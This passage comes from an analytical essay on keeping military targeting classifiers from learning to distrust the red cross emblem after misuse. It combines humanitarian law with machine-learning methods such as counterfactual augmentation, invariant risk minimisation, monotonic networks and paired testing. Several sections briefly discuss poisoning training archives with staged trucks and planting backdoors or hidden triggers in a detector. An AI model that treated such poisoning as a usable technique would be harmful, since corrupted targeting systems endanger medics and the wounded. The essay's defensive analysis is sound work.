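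Perfect records can show that many examples came from one event, but not that the event was staged, because the drone really did film it. If the ten staged trucks in the complete archive all appeared on the same road within an hour, the army could count them as one example, and the weight on the cross would rise only to −1.56 instead of −0.96. But if the trucks belonged to ten smugglers working independently, the same rule would make the army underestimate misuse.

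## What should stay fixed when the model is retrained?

Filters can't reliably remove misuse from an archive, so before an army retrains a classifier, it has to decide what the classifier must not learn from it. The law of armed conflict is a natural place to start, because several of its rules stay the same however badly the enemy behaves.

### Duties that survive the enemy's violations

Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977), one side's violations do not release the other from any of its obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions before an attack. The paragraph covers only violations of "these prohibitions", meaning the ones in Article 51 itself, such as the ban on using civilians to shield military operations. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks Article 38 instead.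 In that case, the better basis for holding the other side to its obligations is Article 1, in which states undertake to respect the whole Protocol "in all circumstances".

The First Geneva Convention (1949) opens with the same promise. Under Article 7, medics cannot renounce the rights the Convention gives them.

The law also bans *reprisals* against medics. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act by which one side tries to force the other to obey the law again. According to the ICRC's online casebook, states used to rely on reprisals because a country already at war can't answer a violation by resorting to force, so it can only respond further with a violation of its own. Fear of that response may encourage compliance. Article 46 of the Convention forbids reprisals against the wounded, medical staff, buildings and equipment that it protects. Article 20 of the Protocol extends the ban to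 civilian medical units and transports, and Article 51(6) extends it to civilians in general, including journalists. The United States has joined the Convention but not the Protocol, so only Article 46 binds it by treaty.

Retraining a classifier is not normally a reprisal, because the engineers are trying to improve accuracy, not put pressure on anyone. The ban on reprisals therefore doesn't stop an army from trusting the red cross emblem less. It is still relevant, because an ambulance crew killed as a result of other people's misuse of the emblem suffers the same harm a reprisal would have inflicted.

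### Doubt about a person or vehicle

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. On their wording, these rules don't cover everyone who carries a protective mark. Military medics aren't civilians because they belong to the armed forces, so the presumption in Article 50 doesn't apply when a soldier can't tell whether a man in uniform is a medic or a rifleman. Military medics have to rely on the rules for medical units instead.

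Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, describe further limits in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The rules apply only when the evidence about a target is mixed. They also think that Article 52(3) doesn't cover means of transport, because vehicles aren't ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. A purpose-built civilian ambulance arguably falls under it anyway, but a pickup truck that a health ministry borrows for a week probably doesn't. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", and Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. No treaty spells out the rule for civil wars.

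The 2015 US Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, partly because fighters might take advantage of one. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed this position and recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The new rule is broader than the Protocol's in one way, because it concerns protection from attack rather than civilian status and so should also cover military medics and their ambulances.

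But the American presumption is also easy to rebut. As Corn explains in the same *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, commanders must believe in good faith that the target is a military objective, but they don't have to meet a fixed standard of proof, and they may take the risk to friendly forces into account. The manual rules out attacks based on "mere speculation", which Corn finds hard to reconcile with a test that otherwise seems to depend on sincerity. It is unclear whether a statistic about other vehicles counts as information about the targeted vehicle or as speculation.

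### One ambulance at a time

Article 13 of the Protocol ties a medical unit's loss of protection to how that unit was used, so one ambulance full of ammunition doesn't end the protection of other ambulances. Similarly, under Article 50(3), a population remains civilian even if some fighters live among it. Individual civilians, including journalists, lose protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting, so a civilian who did so in March may be protected again in April.

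The Supreme Court of Israel considered allegations of repeated misuse in April 2002, during heavy fighting in the West Bank. Physicians for Human Rights complained that soldiers had fired on ambulances, and the state replied that Palestinians had used ambulances to carry explosives. In *Physicians for Human Rights v. The Commander of the IDF Forces* (2002), decided on 8 April, the judges accepted that the army had to act against such abuse but held that it did not justify "sweeping breaches of humanitarian rules". On 28 April, a second ruling in a case of the same name required soldiers' instructions to deal with fair warnings to medical teams and to balance the danger from disguised fighters against the duty to the wounded, taking into account how imminent and severe the threat was.

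Imminence and severity describe the threat a soldier faces. The judges didn't list the general frequency of misuse as a factor, although they left the list open. They also didn't establish how common misuse was. The fighting prevented a full investigation, and the court rejected the petitions after the state assured it that soldiers had orders to obey the law. An account on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, objected that nobody had offered evidence for such a sweeping allegation. If an army had trained a classifier on the state's version of events, the classifier might have learned a rate of misuse that the two sides still disputed.

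### What the threat score must ignore

These rules govern attacks and do not mention threat scores. The two requirements below are inferences from the rules and attackers' incentives, not settled law.

Write the score as s(conduct, mark). For the sake of security, a mark must never lower it:

s(conduct, marked) ≥ s(conduct, unmarked)

If a red cross lowers the score, any attacker can get a lower score just by painting one on a truck. Incer and colleagues proposed a similar safeguard for malware detectors in 2018. Because attackers can easily add harmless-looking material to a malicious program, Incer and colleagues used *monotonic* classifiers, in which adding features can never make a program look safer.

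For the sake of medics, a mark must never raise the score:

s(conduct, marked) ≤ s(conduct, unmarked)

The law entitles medics to display the emblem, and displaying it is not a harmful act. If the emblem raised the score, medics would be in more danger for identifying themselves properly.

Both conditions hold only when the two scores are equal. In the vehicle model, security requires the weight w on the mark to be at least 0 and protecting medics requires it to be at most 0, so w must be 0. The scores must be equal for every kind of conduct, not only on average, because a large network could lower the score of slow marked vehicles and raise the score of fast ones with no average effect.

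Freezing the weight during retraining would not be enough. If an army fixed w at −1.65, the correct value for the complete archive, later misuse could not change the weight, but every armed truck with a painted cross would still benefit from it.

### Why the mark needs its own rule

A score calculated without the mark can put real ambulances in danger. In an invented example, 200 vehicles speed towards the front in a month. Half have a red cross, and 2 of these are hostile. Of the 100 without one, 60 are hostile.

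| Score | Marked vehicles | Unmarked vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the mark | 2% | 60% |
| Ignores the mark | 31% | 31% |

If the classifier ignores the mark, it rates an ambulance as 15 times as dangerous as it is. A loss-minimising machine with a 10% threshold, like the one described earlier, would then strike the ambulance.

Something other than the score therefore has to protect marked vehicles. A separate rule could work in three steps:

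1. When soldiers or software detect a protective mark, or other signs of medical work, the army holds fire whatever the score, unless the vehicle is itself attacking.
2. Soldiers check the vehicle. They might order it to stop, search it or call the organisation that runs it.
3. If they find that the crew is committing harmful acts, they give the warning that the law requires. They consider an attack only if the crew ignores it.

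The first step includes other signs of medical work because some honest crews don't display the emblem. The army also shouldn't skip the check when a vehicle is missing from its list of known ambulances. Article 12 of the Protocol invites each side to tell the other where its medical units are, but units keep their protection even if their side doesn't do this.

The Protocol contains procedures like this for ships and aircraft. Under Article 23, a warship may order certain medical vessels to stop or change course, and a clear refusal counts as a harmful act. Under Article 27, if a medical aircraft strays over enemy-held territory without permission and the enemy recognises it, enemy forces must make all reasonable efforts to order it to land or to protect their interests in some other way. They must also give it time to comply before they attack. The Protocol has no equally detailed procedure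 for road vehicles, so this approach applies to them only by analogy.

Under the separate rule, a painted cross gains an attacker some time but doesn't get the truck past the check. The cross doesn't change the armed truck's score of 0.92 in the vehicle model, so the software still refers it to an officer, and soldiers stop and search it. Even a short delay can be dangerous, because a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour gets three kilometres closer during a three-minute check. That might be all the time that the drone-carrying convoy imagined by White, Kwik and Velenczei needs. If displaying a sign benefits real medics at all, impostors will get some of that benefit too until soldiers can tell them apart.

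### Proxies and ambiguous conduct

Setting w to 0 doesn't remove the influence of proxies, such as convoy movement, which gained a weight of +0.28 in the earlier example.

Engineers could extend the two requirements to proxies by checking each feature against them. A feature shouldn't raise the score if a genuine crew can't do its job without it, and it shouldn't lower the score if an attacker could adopt it and still carry out the attack. Regular stops at clinics shouldn't change the score either way, because medics have to make them and attackers can imitate them. A mounted machine gun may raise the score, since no ambulance needs one. Ignoring a clear order to stop may also raise it, provided that the crew heard and understood the order.

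Speed and route are harder to judge because ambulances also have to hurry towards the front to collect the wounded. Weapons are ambiguous because Article 13(2) lets medics and their guards carry some. If engineers applied the first question strictly, they would have to delete speed and route from the vehicle model, and could keep weapons only if the camera could tell a machine gun from a guard's rifle. An army could hardly rank vehicles with what was left. It would be more practical to delete features that mainly reveal medical work, keep ambiguous conduct, and rely on the separate rule to stop a high score from leading straight to an attack.

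A score can treat marked and unmarked vehicles identically and still change when misuse increases. Suppose that, of 100 speeding vehicles marked with a cross, the number that are hostile rises from 2 to 20. A score that ignores the mark then rises from 31% to 40% for every speeding vehicle. Selective recording does more damage, since the score reaches 58% with no additional misuse if analysts save only 4 of the 98 harmless trips by marked vehicles.

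### The case for following the rate of misuse

One objection to all this is that soldiers' lives depend on accurate estimates. Suppose an analyst sees conduct that is 20 times as common among hostile marked vehicles as among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds that the vehicle is hostile by 20:

new odds = old odds × 20

In a district where 1% of marked vehicles are hostile, the odds that one is hostile rise from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of 17%. In a district where 20% are hostile, the odds rise from 1/4 to 5, a probability of 83%. If soldiers treat both districts the same, they will either endanger too many medics in the first or let through too many attackers in the second.

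Some legal practice supports this view. The American manual lets commanders consider the danger to their own troops. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects armies that use AI to turn legal doubt into a number, for instance by deciding that 80% certainty leaves no doubt. With that threshold, the same conduct would leave doubt in the first district but not in the second.

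A fixed rule can also reward the side that breaks the law. Nasu and Watts quote W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, who complained that a presumption of civilian status puts the whole burden on the attacking force. They also report that the rapporteur at the conference that drafted the Protocol thought it unfortunate to adopt a rule that soldiers were unlikely to follow. If troops believe that a rule is getting them killed, they may disregard it entirely. A classifier that adjusts to the rate of misuse can at least give the cross more weight again when misuse declines.

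These arguments justify less than they seem to. Vestner argues that the threshold for certainty must be at least 50%, because below that, uncertainty exceeds certainty. If soldiers knew nothing else about a marked vehicle, a misuse rate of 20% would therefore leave plenty of doubt. The rate matters when it is combined with ambiguous conduct, but then so does any error in it, and no army is known to have a reliable figure. If the true rate is 1% but the system uses 20% from a selective archive, it will report an 83% probability of misuse when the correct figure is 17%.

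### The case for a fixed rule

Updating the classifier to follow the rate of misuse can also destroy the cross's value as a signal. Honest crews may remove a cross that attracts suspicion, as some already have for fear of drawing fire. Suppose 990 honest vehicles and 10 hostile ones carry the cross, and half of the remaining honest crews remove it each time the army grows more suspicious. After five rounds, about 31 honest vehicles and 10 hostile ones remain. The rate of misuse has risen from 1% to 24% without any new misuse. A classifier that follows the rate will become still more suspicious, which gives the remaining honest crews another reason to remove their crosses.

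Updating also penalizes people who aren't responsible for the misuse. Ambulance crews can't stop smugglers from stealing ambulances, can't lower the rate by behaving better, and have no way to challenge the number. Saboteurs benefit, and armies end up discounting protective signals because enemies fake them, as White, Kwik and Velenczei fear. Armies may also have selfish reasons to keep the rule. In 2002, the Israeli government told the Supreme Court that its forces had to respect humanitarian rules for practical reasons as well as legal and moral ones.

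This position is easiest to defend at a checkpoint, where soldiers can search a vehicle instead of guessing. It is much harder to defend for a drone over enemy territory, which can't order anyone to stop. The operators can watch for longer, try to contact the organisation that runs the ambulance or wait until the vehicle does something clearly hostile. Each of these takes time, and some attacks will get through. A fixed rule shifts some of the danger of misuse from medics to soldiers.

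### The case against letting a classifier decide

A third position is that no classifier should decide whether someone is protected. The law requires people to judge whether an act was harmful to the enemy, whether it fell outside a unit's humanitarian function and whether a warning was adequate. A camera records few of the facts needed for those judgments. Human Rights Watch and others have argued that nobody can reduce the rules on targeting to numbers.

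Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, emphasise the speed of these systems and argue that software removes the pauses in which people can check information and express doubt. They cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds. At the 1,000 targets an hour that the Pentagon reportedly hopes to generate, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each.

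Woodcock and Dorsey's main example is a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, most of them children. According to reports they cite, analysts had questioned the database's classification of the school years earlier, but nobody corrected it. A former intelligence analyst said that many records had gone years without review, although internal rules required one every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI helped turn old information into an attack before anyone checked it, but they don't claim that AI created the error. The Pentagon had not published an official account when they wrote in July 2026. No protective mark was involved in the strike, but an outdated record of a stolen ambulance could cause the same kind of mistake.

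Human judgment also fails. The submarine commander who sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* presumed it was carrying troops despite its markings. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one reportedly did with Lavender, is hardly making a contextual judgment. Even when an officer makes the final decision, someone still has to decide how the software should treat a red cross, because the software's score may determine which vehicles the officer sees.

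### Where the positions part

All three positions can accept that a cross alone never justifies an attack, that a vehicle firing on troops may be attacked, and that soldiers should search more vehicles where misuse is common. The first two disagree about whether misuse by other people may tip the decision towards attacking a marked vehicle when its own conduct leaves real doubt. Those who would update say it may, because the rate of misuse is evidence, while those who would keep the rule fixed say it may not, because the crew isn't responsible for that rate.

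The law reserves the red cross for people whom nobody may attack, so using it as evidence against them defeats its purpose. A mounted machine gun, by contrast, counts against a truck because it can form part of an attack. This difference remains even though every weight in a classifier comes from other vehicles.

The third position is about who decides, and it can be combined with either of the others. An officer who has heard that one marked ambulance in five carries weapons may give the marking less weight, just as a retrained classifier may. Armies therefore need a rule about what officers may do with the rate of misuse, even if no software uses it.

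The law favours the fixed rule for attacks, since a medical unit loses protection through its own misuse, not that of other units. The law doesn't settle every case, partly because the American standard allows so much discretion. It is sensible to let the rate of misuse determine how many vehicles soldiers check, but not whether they attack. An error in the rate may then delay patients unnecessarily or lead soldiers to search too few vehicles. Either can lead to deaths, but the error won't make an innocent ambulance a target.

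### What may change

An army may still use what it learns from misuse to retrain its classifier on new evidence of conduct. If smugglers begin to fix rocket launchers under the roofs of vans, engineers can add footage of the launchers, with and without a red cross on the van. But the conduct that Article 13(2) permits stays permitted. A guard's rifle at a real medical unit is not a harmful act, however many false ambulances carry armed men.

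The army may also act on intelligence about a particular vehicle, such as the number plate of a stolen ambulance. This is evidence about that vehicle, not about everyone who displays the same sign. The evidence should have an expiry date, because the police may return the ambulance to its hospital a week later.

Finally, the army may change how it verifies vehicles. Article 15 of the Protocol gives civilian medics access to places where people need them, subject to any supervisory and safety measures that a party considers necessary. After a series of thefts, the army can therefore add checkpoints, agree on routes and inspect vehicles more closely. Article 10 limits these measures by requiring that the wounded receive care with the least possible delay. Soldiers might therefore search an ambulance returning from a hospital but let one carrying a patient straight through, unless they have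 specific information about it.

Better verification also takes people and good records. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An army that makes such cuts will find it harder to check a suspicious ambulance, and its officers will have to rely more on the classifier's score.

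## Can training keep it fixed?

In the vehicle model, an engineer can stop the red cross from affecting the threat score by setting its weight to 0. A network that works from pixels has no single weight for the cross, so engineers must either train it not to respond to the cross or build it so that it can't. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for text and ordinary photographs. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any of them on an emblem classifier.

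### Copies that differ only in the mark

*Counterfactual augmentation* adds an edited copy of every training example, with the same label. The edit removes the red cross from a vehicle that has one and adds one to a vehicle that doesn't.

In the complete vehicle archive, this produces 11,000 images with a cross and 11,000 without, with hostile vehicles in 510 of each, so the weight on the cross is 0. The weight is also 0 in the archive that kept incidents but few ordinary trips, where each group has 5,050 images, 510 of them showing hostile vehicles. Staged trucks can't change the weight either, because each one gains a copy without a cross that is also labelled hostile.

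This works only if the network can't distinguish a real cross from one added by editing. If it can, it may treat them as two different marks. In the complete archive, 1% of the vehicles with real crosses are hostile, compared with 5% of those with added crosses, so the network could keep the old weight of −1.65 for real crosses. Engineers could erase and redraw the real crosses too, but then the training data would contain no untouched crosses.

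The copies also leave proxies in place. An ambulance without its cross still travels in a convoy, and convoy movement keeps its weight of +0.28 in the selective archive.

A recent image method shows how much this kind of editing might help. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses software to cut out the main object in each photograph, and trains on generated variants of the image. On three standard datasets, its accuracy on the worst group was 12 to 22 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Some of that gain may come from group DRO, which the method uses in its last stage. The method would need changes for emblems. A red cross is painted on the vehicle itself, so it would probably remain if the software preserved the vehicle and varied the background.

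### Matching the scores of marked and unmarked vehicles

Editing thousands of images convincingly is hard. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that needs no edited copies, only a record of which examples have the mark. They call a model f *counterfactually invariant* if, apart from cases with zero probability,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

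Here z records whether the vehicle has a cross, and X(z) is the picture that the camera would have taken in that case. An archive never contains both pictures of the same moment, so engineers can't check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead worked out statistical patterns that any invariant model must show, and added a penalty to the training loss when a model departs from them. They used two penalties, where D measures how much two sets of scores differ:

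- **Marginal penalty:** D(all marked, all unmarked)
- **Conditional penalty:** D(harmless marked, harmless unmarked) + D(hostile marked, hostile unmarked)

The right penalty depends on the causal direction between the label and the image. If a crew's hostile purpose causes the conduct that the camera records, then the label causes the image, and Veitch and colleagues show that the conditional penalty is correct.

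An invented example shows why. Suppose weapons are visible on 80% of hostile vehicles and 2% of harmless ones, whether or not they have a cross. A model that uses only visible weapons gives high scores to 80% of hostile vehicles and 2% of harmless ones, both marked and unmarked, so the conditional penalty is zero. But if 5% of unmarked vehicles and 1% of marked ones are hostile, the model gives high scores to 5.9% of unmarked vehicles and 2.8% of marked ones. The marginal penalty is therefore above zero, even though the model doesn't use the cross. To close the gap, the model would have to treat the cross as evidence of hostility or give less weight to weapons.

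Sometimes the picture causes the label, as when an analyst judges a vehicle hostile from the footage alone. The marginal penalty is then correct if a hidden common cause links the mark to the label. For example, one district might have both more marked vehicles and stricter analysts. If the link comes from selective recording instead, the conditional penalty is correct, provided the link is entirely spurious. An army's archive probably mixes labels from searches with labels from footage, so its engineers would need to know where each label came from.

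Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on product reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a meaningless signal, then reversed the signal to see whether the model's predictions changed. With the conditional penalty, which was correct for these data, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed. With the marginal penalty, 2.8% changed at the lowest, and accuracy fell badly. In another experiment, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

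Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because it compares groups, not individual vehicles. A cross could raise some ambulances' scores and lower others' while the overall spread stayed the same. The conditional penalty also depends on very few examples. The complete archive has only 10 hostile marked vehicles, so adding 10 staged trucks would make half of that group staged.

The method also assumes that, among vehicles with the same label, the rest of the picture doesn't vary with the mark. Smugglers who paint on a red cross are likely to hide their weapons too. If weapons were visible on only 10% of hostile marked vehicles, the conditional penalty would discourage the model from using weapons as evidence at all. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard useful information in such cases.

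### Learning from several districts

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for links that stay the same in different places or periods, which researchers call *environments*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so a model should ignore the grass and rely on the animal's shape.

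In the practical version of IRM, training minimises the sum over all environments e of

R_e + λ × (dR_e/dv at v = 1)²

R_e is the model's average loss in environment e. v multiplies every total z before the model converts it into a score. If a value of v slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in one district, the scores there are too moderate or too extreme, and training adds a penalty. λ sets the weight of that penalty.

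Suppose an army collects equal amounts of footage from an eastern and a western district. In both, 10% of vehicles are hostile and 10% of harmless vehicles have a cross. If h is the share of hostile vehicles with a cross, the weight on the cross that fits a district is the logarithm of the ratio of h/(1 − h) to 0.1/0.9.

| Hostile vehicles with a cross | Weight in the east | Weight in the west | Ordinary training on both |
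|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in the east, 5% in the west | −1.69 | −0.75 | −1.12 |
| 20% in both | +0.81 | +0.81 | +0.81 |

In the first row, no single weight on the cross suits both districts, so IRM discourages the classifier from using it. In the second row, the cross looks like a reliable sign of danger, so IRM does not discourage its use.

The best recent evidence for IRM comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on nine combinations of three datasets and three causes of false links, including selective sampling. When they reversed the false link in the final test, IRM was 7 to 58 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases. On data like the training data, where the false link still helped, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate.

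They also used real biographies to train models to tell two professions apart. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and the test data reversed the pattern. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose only from 8% to 47%, still worse than chance. Vehicles that look alike apart from the cross might be similarly hard to classify.

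Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network, and built environments that differed in the strength of the link. They report that in earlier work on pairs of sentences, IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of writing, but did better when researchers designed the environments around a known bias. Splitting an archive by month or district may therefore achieve little unless the misuse also varied between them.

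### Proofs that it can fail

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a mathematical model in which some features always have the same relationship with the label and others have one that varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal classifier only if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. If 20 independent features of ambulances, such as their spacing, colour and stops at clinics, varied in this way, an army would need at least 21 suitably different sets of footage. With fewer, a classifier that uses only the unreliable features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one.

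Their result for non-linear models is more worrying for large networks. They proved that a model can score almost perfectly on the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal model on the training data, yet have nearly zero accuracy when the unreliable links reverse. An engineer who tested the model only on familiar footage would not detect this failure.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can fail even on very simple problems and is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. This sensitivity matters when an archive holds only 10 hostile marked vehicles, because a chance split of 2 in the east and 8 in the west could look like a real difference between the districts.

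These older results are consistent with the newer successes. Grunenwald and colleagues mostly planted one simple false link at a time and made it vary, conditions that favour IRM. An emblem with many proxies and few examples is closer to the difficult cases in the proofs.

An army moving to a new front might instead use *domain adaptation*, which adjusts a model using unlabelled footage from the new place. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most existing methods adapted poorly when the data contained spurious correlations and little new footage was available, and that some did worse than ordinary training. Several of these methods have the model label the new footage itself, so they can spread its mistakes, as retraining on a model's own output does.

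### When the enemy influences every environment

If fighters misuse the red cross at the same rate in both districts, as in the second row of the table above, a training method that keeps whatever is stable will keep the consequences of that misuse. Careless recording has the same effect if analysts save incidents and discard ordinary trips at the same rates in every district. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a linear model that if a false link is identical in every environment, no amount of data can separate it from the reliable features.

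An adversary could also make a good signal look unreliable. Suppose weapons are visible on 2% of harmless vehicles everywhere, but fighters show them on 80% of their vehicles in the east and only 10% in the west. The weight that fits the data is 5.28 in the east and 1.69 in the west. IRM could then discount visible weapons because the two weights differ, even though visible weapons are a sign of danger in both places.

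Zhou and colleagues compared how three training methods did on the worst group in photographs of faces (CelebA) and birds (Waterbirds).

| Method | Faces, low diversity | Faces, high diversity | Birds, low diversity | Birds, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76% | 89% | 68% | 84% |
| IRM | 82% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Group DRO | 85% | 91% | 79% | 87% |

Ordinary training on the better data beat both special methods on the worse data. The "high-diversity" data also had a much weaker false link, so diversity doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that an army would gain more from collecting data on ordinary ambulance trips than from changing its training method. Group DRO did best throughout, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that methods that give rare groups more weight can also amplify planted examples.

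Zhou and colleagues suggest checking the data before trying IRM. For each feature, engineers calculate its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest from the highest. If the difference for the red cross is close to zero, IRM probably won't remove its influence. The check can't show whether the stable correlation comes from honest use, misuse or poor records.

An army could improve its chances by adding a training environment that the enemy can't influence, such as a set of edited images in which the cross appears equally often on hostile and harmless vehicles. The weight on the cross that fits those images is 0, so a weight of +0.81 in the field would no longer look stable across environments. This combines IRM with counterfactual augmentation, and it shares the weakness of augmentation if the network can recognise edited images.

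### Networks that can respond in only one direction

A *monotonic* network guarantees that raising a chosen input never lowers the output or, in the decreasing case, never raises it. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the basic construction. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. If no weight is negative and the function never decreases, a larger input can't produce a smaller output at any layer.

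Engineers can limit the guarantee to certain inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a design in which they choose, for each input, whether the output may only rise with it, only fall with it or do either. That choice controls the signs of the weights in the first layer, and the weights in later layers can't be negative. With the usual functions between layers, the output of a network whose weights are all non-negative can only curve upwards. The network couldn't learn, for example, that a second visible rifle adds a lot to the threat and a tenth adds very little. Newer designs use other functions to avoid this problem.

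If engineers trained the vehicle model so that a cross could never lower the score, training on the complete archive would give the cross a weight of 0 instead of −1.65. Training on the selective archive would still give +0.81, which already satisfies the constraint. The opposite constraint would stop the cross from raising the score but would allow −1.65. Imposing both constraints would force the weight to 0, which has the same effect as deleting the input.

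Monotonicity is therefore more useful for other inputs. Engineers could guarantee that obeying an order to stop never raises the score, whatever the training data contains. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that companies already use monotonic models in ranking systems, and that a credit bureau has patented one for credit risk.

The guarantee applies to the cross itself only if a separate detector supplies it as an input. Even then, the rest of the network can still detect the cross in the image or infer it from proxies.

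If the guarantee isn't built into the network, engineers can penalise violations during training, which doesn't ensure that the network follows the rule, or check the finished network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that this check is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative totals with zero. One pair of inputs can prove that a network breaks the rule, but proving that no such pair exists may require searching an enormous number of cases, and no known method is fast for every network. Wurm found the same difficulty for counterfactual fairness, which requires the output to stay the same when a protected characteristic changes. A requirement that the score ignore the cross has the same form. Detecting whether a network contains a hidden trigger is even harder in the worst case, although particular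 networks may be easy to check.

### A rule outside the score

An army can also leave the score unchanged and rely on a separate rule, like the one in the previous section, to block an attack when a detector finds a protective sign. Devitt and colleagues call a machine with such a rule "MinAI", short for minimally just AI. It decides only what a weapon must not do, while their "MaxAI" would also decide when to use lethal force. They consider MaxAI a remote prospect.

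Devitt and colleagues list the eight combinations of what an object is, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. A strike on a protected object goes ahead only if the operator and the machine both fail to recognise it. If each missed 10% of ambulances independently, they would both miss the same ambulance only 1% of the time. But dust and darkness affect people and cameras alike, so the real figure could be as high as 10%. The list also includes a military drawback, which is that the machine stops the operator from attacking a truck falsely marked as protected.

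The rule resists most of the poisoning described so far, because the block still works even if misuse pushes the weight on the cross to −3 or +3. The detector is also harder to corrupt through misuse than a threat classifier. Its training labels record whether a picture contains a red cross, so "yes" is the correct label for an ammunition truck with a painted cross. Training on ten thousand such trucks would teach the detector nothing false about what a cross looks like.

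Engineers could accidentally undo this advantage. After several attacks from false ambulances, they might label those detections as mistakes and retrain the detector to ignore crosses on similar vehicles. The detector would then be estimating whether a vehicle is hostile instead of whether it displays a cross. Its labels should record only whether a sign is visible, and soldiers should check by other means whether the vehicle is entitled to display it.

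An attacker can still corrupt the detector by deleting labels from stored pictures or planting a backdoor, and can fool it without touching its training data. Devitt and colleagues describe a campaign to make the symbols on a hospital unreadable to cameras, which would leave only a threat score to judge the hospital by. They also suggest that if a tank has a red cross painted on its side, software should also detect the tank's outline. This would catch disguised tanks but not stolen ambulances, which soldiers would still have to check. Cryptographic signs might make that check quicker.

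### Testing the same scene with and without the mark

Just Security recommends pass/fail tests that a targeting algorithm fails if it proposes a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the system had been validated for local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

These tests would catch a system that can't detect emblems, but they would miss some changes in how it uses them. In the vehicle model, an ambulance speeding towards the front stays below the 0.7 threshold until the weight on the cross reaches about +1.35. A model with a weight of −2 would pass by a wider margin, but it would also fail to refer an armed truck with a painted cross to an officer. The army therefore needs to test that the model still refers armed, marked trucks to an officer for a check, and to measure the effect of the cross directly.

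A paired test does this by giving the model two versions of each scene that differ only in the cross. Suppose the old model has a weight of 0 on the cross, and the army retrains it on the selective archive, which raises the weight to +0.81 and changes nothing else.

| Scene | No cross, either model | Cross, old model | Cross, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, away from the front | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
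| Slow, towards the front | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Fast, towards the front | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Fast, towards the front, weapons visible | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

None of the three unarmed vehicles crosses the threshold, so a pass/fail test would not detect a problem. But the cross now raises every score, by 0.11 on average. If the army allows a difference of at most 0.02, the retrained model fails in all four scenes. The change is clearer in the totals (z) before the model converts them into scores. The gap there is 0.81 every time, while a large change in z can have little effect on a score near 0 or 1.

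Changes can also cancel out in an average. If the cross lowered the score by 0.2 in two scenes and raised it by 0.2 in two others, the average difference would be zero. The army should average the absolute differences and report the largest one too.

An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues shows why overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test. They trained models on film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name usually came with praise and Adam Sandler's with criticism. They then tested three versions of each review: the original, one with the name that matched its opinion, and one with the misleading name. The misleading name reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 76% to 57%, while a model trained with strong IRM fell only from 72% to 67%. Yet when the results were pooled, the ordinary model looked better, at 74% against 70%.

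If engineers use the same software to edit the training and test pictures, a network may pass the test because it recognises that the crosses are edited, and still react to real ones. A better test would use film of real ambulances driven twice along the same route, once with the cross covered. For armed trucks, the army would probably have to rely on edited images, because painting a red cross on one would probably break the First Geneva Convention, even for a test film.

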